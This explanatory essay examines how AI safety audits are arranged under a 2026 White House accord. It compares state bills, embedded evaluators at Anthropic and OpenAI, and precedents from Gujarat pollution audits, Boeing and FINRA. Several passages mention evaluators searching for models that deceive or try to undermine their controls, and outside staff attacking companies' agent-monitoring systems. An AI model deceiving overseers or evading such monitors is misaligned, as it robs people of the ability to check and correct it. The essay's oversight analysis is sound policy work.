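The accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 lets each company choose its auditor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, for instance to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

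The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended. A company that designed its monitoring to catch only the crudest escapes could therefore pass if the monitoring caught those reliably. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the administration agreed on dates on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance. Auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to check against.

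An auditor's findings go to the board committee, which also judges whether the company has complied. Nothing in the accord's four layers sends them to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. In November the Associated Press found that the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

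Officials are unlikely to have audit results in time for their own first assessment. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' minimum standards are due.

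### State licences and yearly audits

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have given the state influence over audits that companies pay for. It would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have volunteered for certification and gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have revoked the licence of a body that lost its independence from the industry.

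The certifiers would have sent the attorney general and the legislature a yearly report with combined results and their view of the risks. Officials could have learned from the combined results that a quarter of models had failed a cybersecurity check, for instance, but not which ones. The lawsuit protection would also have made it harder for a person harmed by a wrongly certified model to win compensation.

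The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. The state would have learned who the auditors were and what people complained about, but the register would not have given it the auditors' findings.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. A fixed yearly date makes it harder for a developer to delay an audit when it expects a bad result, though the developer may release several models between audits. An Illinois official will learn much more from a full audit report than from a summary the developer has edited.

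### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, described access like an employee's. A month later, Reuters reported that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations.

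On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six METR employees have desks and company computers, but they cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

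Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed text.

These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It is developing three tiers for evaluators, and those in the lowest work on a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as another evaluator and describes early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

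### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Each assessor has its own terms.

Apollo Research has the longest pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will look for models trying to undermine the controls on them, or on their successors, during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence but can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,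 Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce, another non-profit, has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce but covers computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models and will instead send them, unredacted, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public, and governments that depend on public reports, therefore won't see the pilot's results for internal models, which are the ones they know least about.

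METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles a consultant more than an auditor.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can talk substantively. An engineer with embarrassing information is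 unlikely to contact Apollo under those conditions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the pilots as useful research but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would mean that none of the four invited evaluators is an auditor in the strict sense.

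| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What reaches the government |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Nothing that the four layers require |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | The developer, among licensed bodies | Combined results and an assessment of risks, yearly |
| AB 1405 (2025 text) | The client, among enrolled auditors | The auditors' details and complaints about them |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | The public report |
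| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | A public report that leaves out internal-only models |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose their auditors and often paid them less than an honest audit would cost. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

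The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then revisited a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements.

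Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The re-checks put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that passed.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate readings, made the largest reductions.

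Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain all of the improvement. Under the old system, honesty could cost an auditor money. Suppose an audit contract is worth $1 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 60%. The harsh report then costs the auditor an expected $500,000 in the next year alone. Under the new system, auditors are assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a pool, so a harsh report costs them nothing, and the re-checks make a false report risky.

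The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without re-checks might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

### Applying the experiment to AI

Lawmakers could copy the payment system fairly easily. Developers would pay into a fund, much as New York will charge them for its new office, and a public body would assign and pay the auditors. Random assignment is harder with so few qualified organisations. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A state that chose at random from three or four auditors might send one with no experience of biology to check a biological risk assessment. Developers would also object to sharing secrets with an auditor they hadn't vetted. The public body could vet auditors once and then choose at random among those with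 the right skills.

The re-checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. Someone who doubts a chimney reading can measure the chimney again with the same instrument. An AI result may depend on a model version that the developer has since replaced, or on an employee's answer in an interview. Even with the same model, outputs vary. Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 dangerous requests and reports that it complied with five, when its true compliance rate is 5%, or about ten in 200. A new run of 200 requests could easily produce between four and 16, so an honest re-check might appear to confirm the false report.

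Keeping the evidence from an audit would help more than repeating the test. If auditors had to save the exact model version, every request and every answer, a government checker could read the original record and recount the results. Checking a small random sample would probably expose widespread errors, as it would with a benchmark's answer key. The records would have to be complete, because an auditor could delete an embarrassing run before handing them over.

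Human auditors also can't read all the records that large groups of AI agents produce. METR's team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face attack, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that those agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. A second team using the same AI tools might repeat the first team's mistakes, so agreement between the two teams would be weaker evidence than agreement between two pollution readings from the same chimney.

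The experiment also took place where a regulator could punish plants. Under the White House accord, even an honest auditor would report to a company's board, and the government might never hear of the problems the auditor found. Changing how auditors are paid would make their reports more truthful, but it would not give officials a right to see them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft certification shows what a regulator can miss when it relies on the manufacturer's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

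The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. In Boeing's early design, it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

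In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not given the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but two groups who needed to know, key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training, told investigators that they did not.

Some of the employees who worked for the FAA inside Boeing felt undue pressure. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents reported it. But delegation doesn't explain everything. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have deceived a larger FAA as well.

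Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and can penalise managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS, and the law restricts delegation until officials have reviewed the most important safety assumptions. But in February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganised programme still left room for retaliation.

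AI developers also change systems after assessing them, and the White House accord doesn't require them to tell an official when they do. The accord's internal teams represent only their companies, whereas Boeing's delegated staff legally represented the FAA, which kept the power to refuse certification.

### The case for private auditors

The argument for private auditors is that government has too few skilled people. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times CAISSI's yearly allocation, though donors may pay it over several years. METR can also put skilled people to work quickly. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where a METR employee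 worked with one from Redwood Research.

Private organisations can grow and change their methods without waiting for a legislature, and they can work in several countries. Like the institutes, they may also get information that a developer would hide from a regulator. Both companies' monitoring systems are presumably safer because outsiders attacked them first.

This kind of access creates security risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive, but an auditor with employee-like access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies.

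The critics' best evidence is that the agreements let developers decide which auditors to admit, what they see and whether they return. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that independent checks become weaker when companies police their own models and nobody clarifies the government's role in testing. An embedded evaluator may also make a company look more open than it is. A minister who hears that six outsiders have examined a model may see less need to ask CAISI or UK AISI to test it, even if the outsiders studied only one training run.

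According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, described assessors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The three had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed them over inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to assessors.

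### An industry self-regulatory body

Developers could also pay for a shared body that sets standards and inspects all of them. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body could employ specialists who would not have enough work at a single auditor, and a developer that disliked its findings could not simply hire another auditor.

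American finance has a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them from the industry. Its members fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Brokers generally must join to deal with the public, so they can't avoid an inspection by leaving.

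Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and grade plants. Operators had a strong reason to take the grades seriously, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies may share a similar interest after the incidents of 2026. But most nuclear operators at the time had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and might use an inspection to learn a rival's methods or delay its release.

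Both bodies also work alongside a government regulator with legal powers. Federal inspectors work at every American nuclear plant, regardless of the plant's industry rating. An AI body without a regulator behind it would depend on its members' willingness to accept embarrassment. Its largest members would also pay most of its budget.

CAISSI could take on part of the regulator's role by re-checking a random sample of the body's inspections, as the technical staff did in Gujarat. It would need access to the same models and records, but a developer could refuse this under the current agreements.
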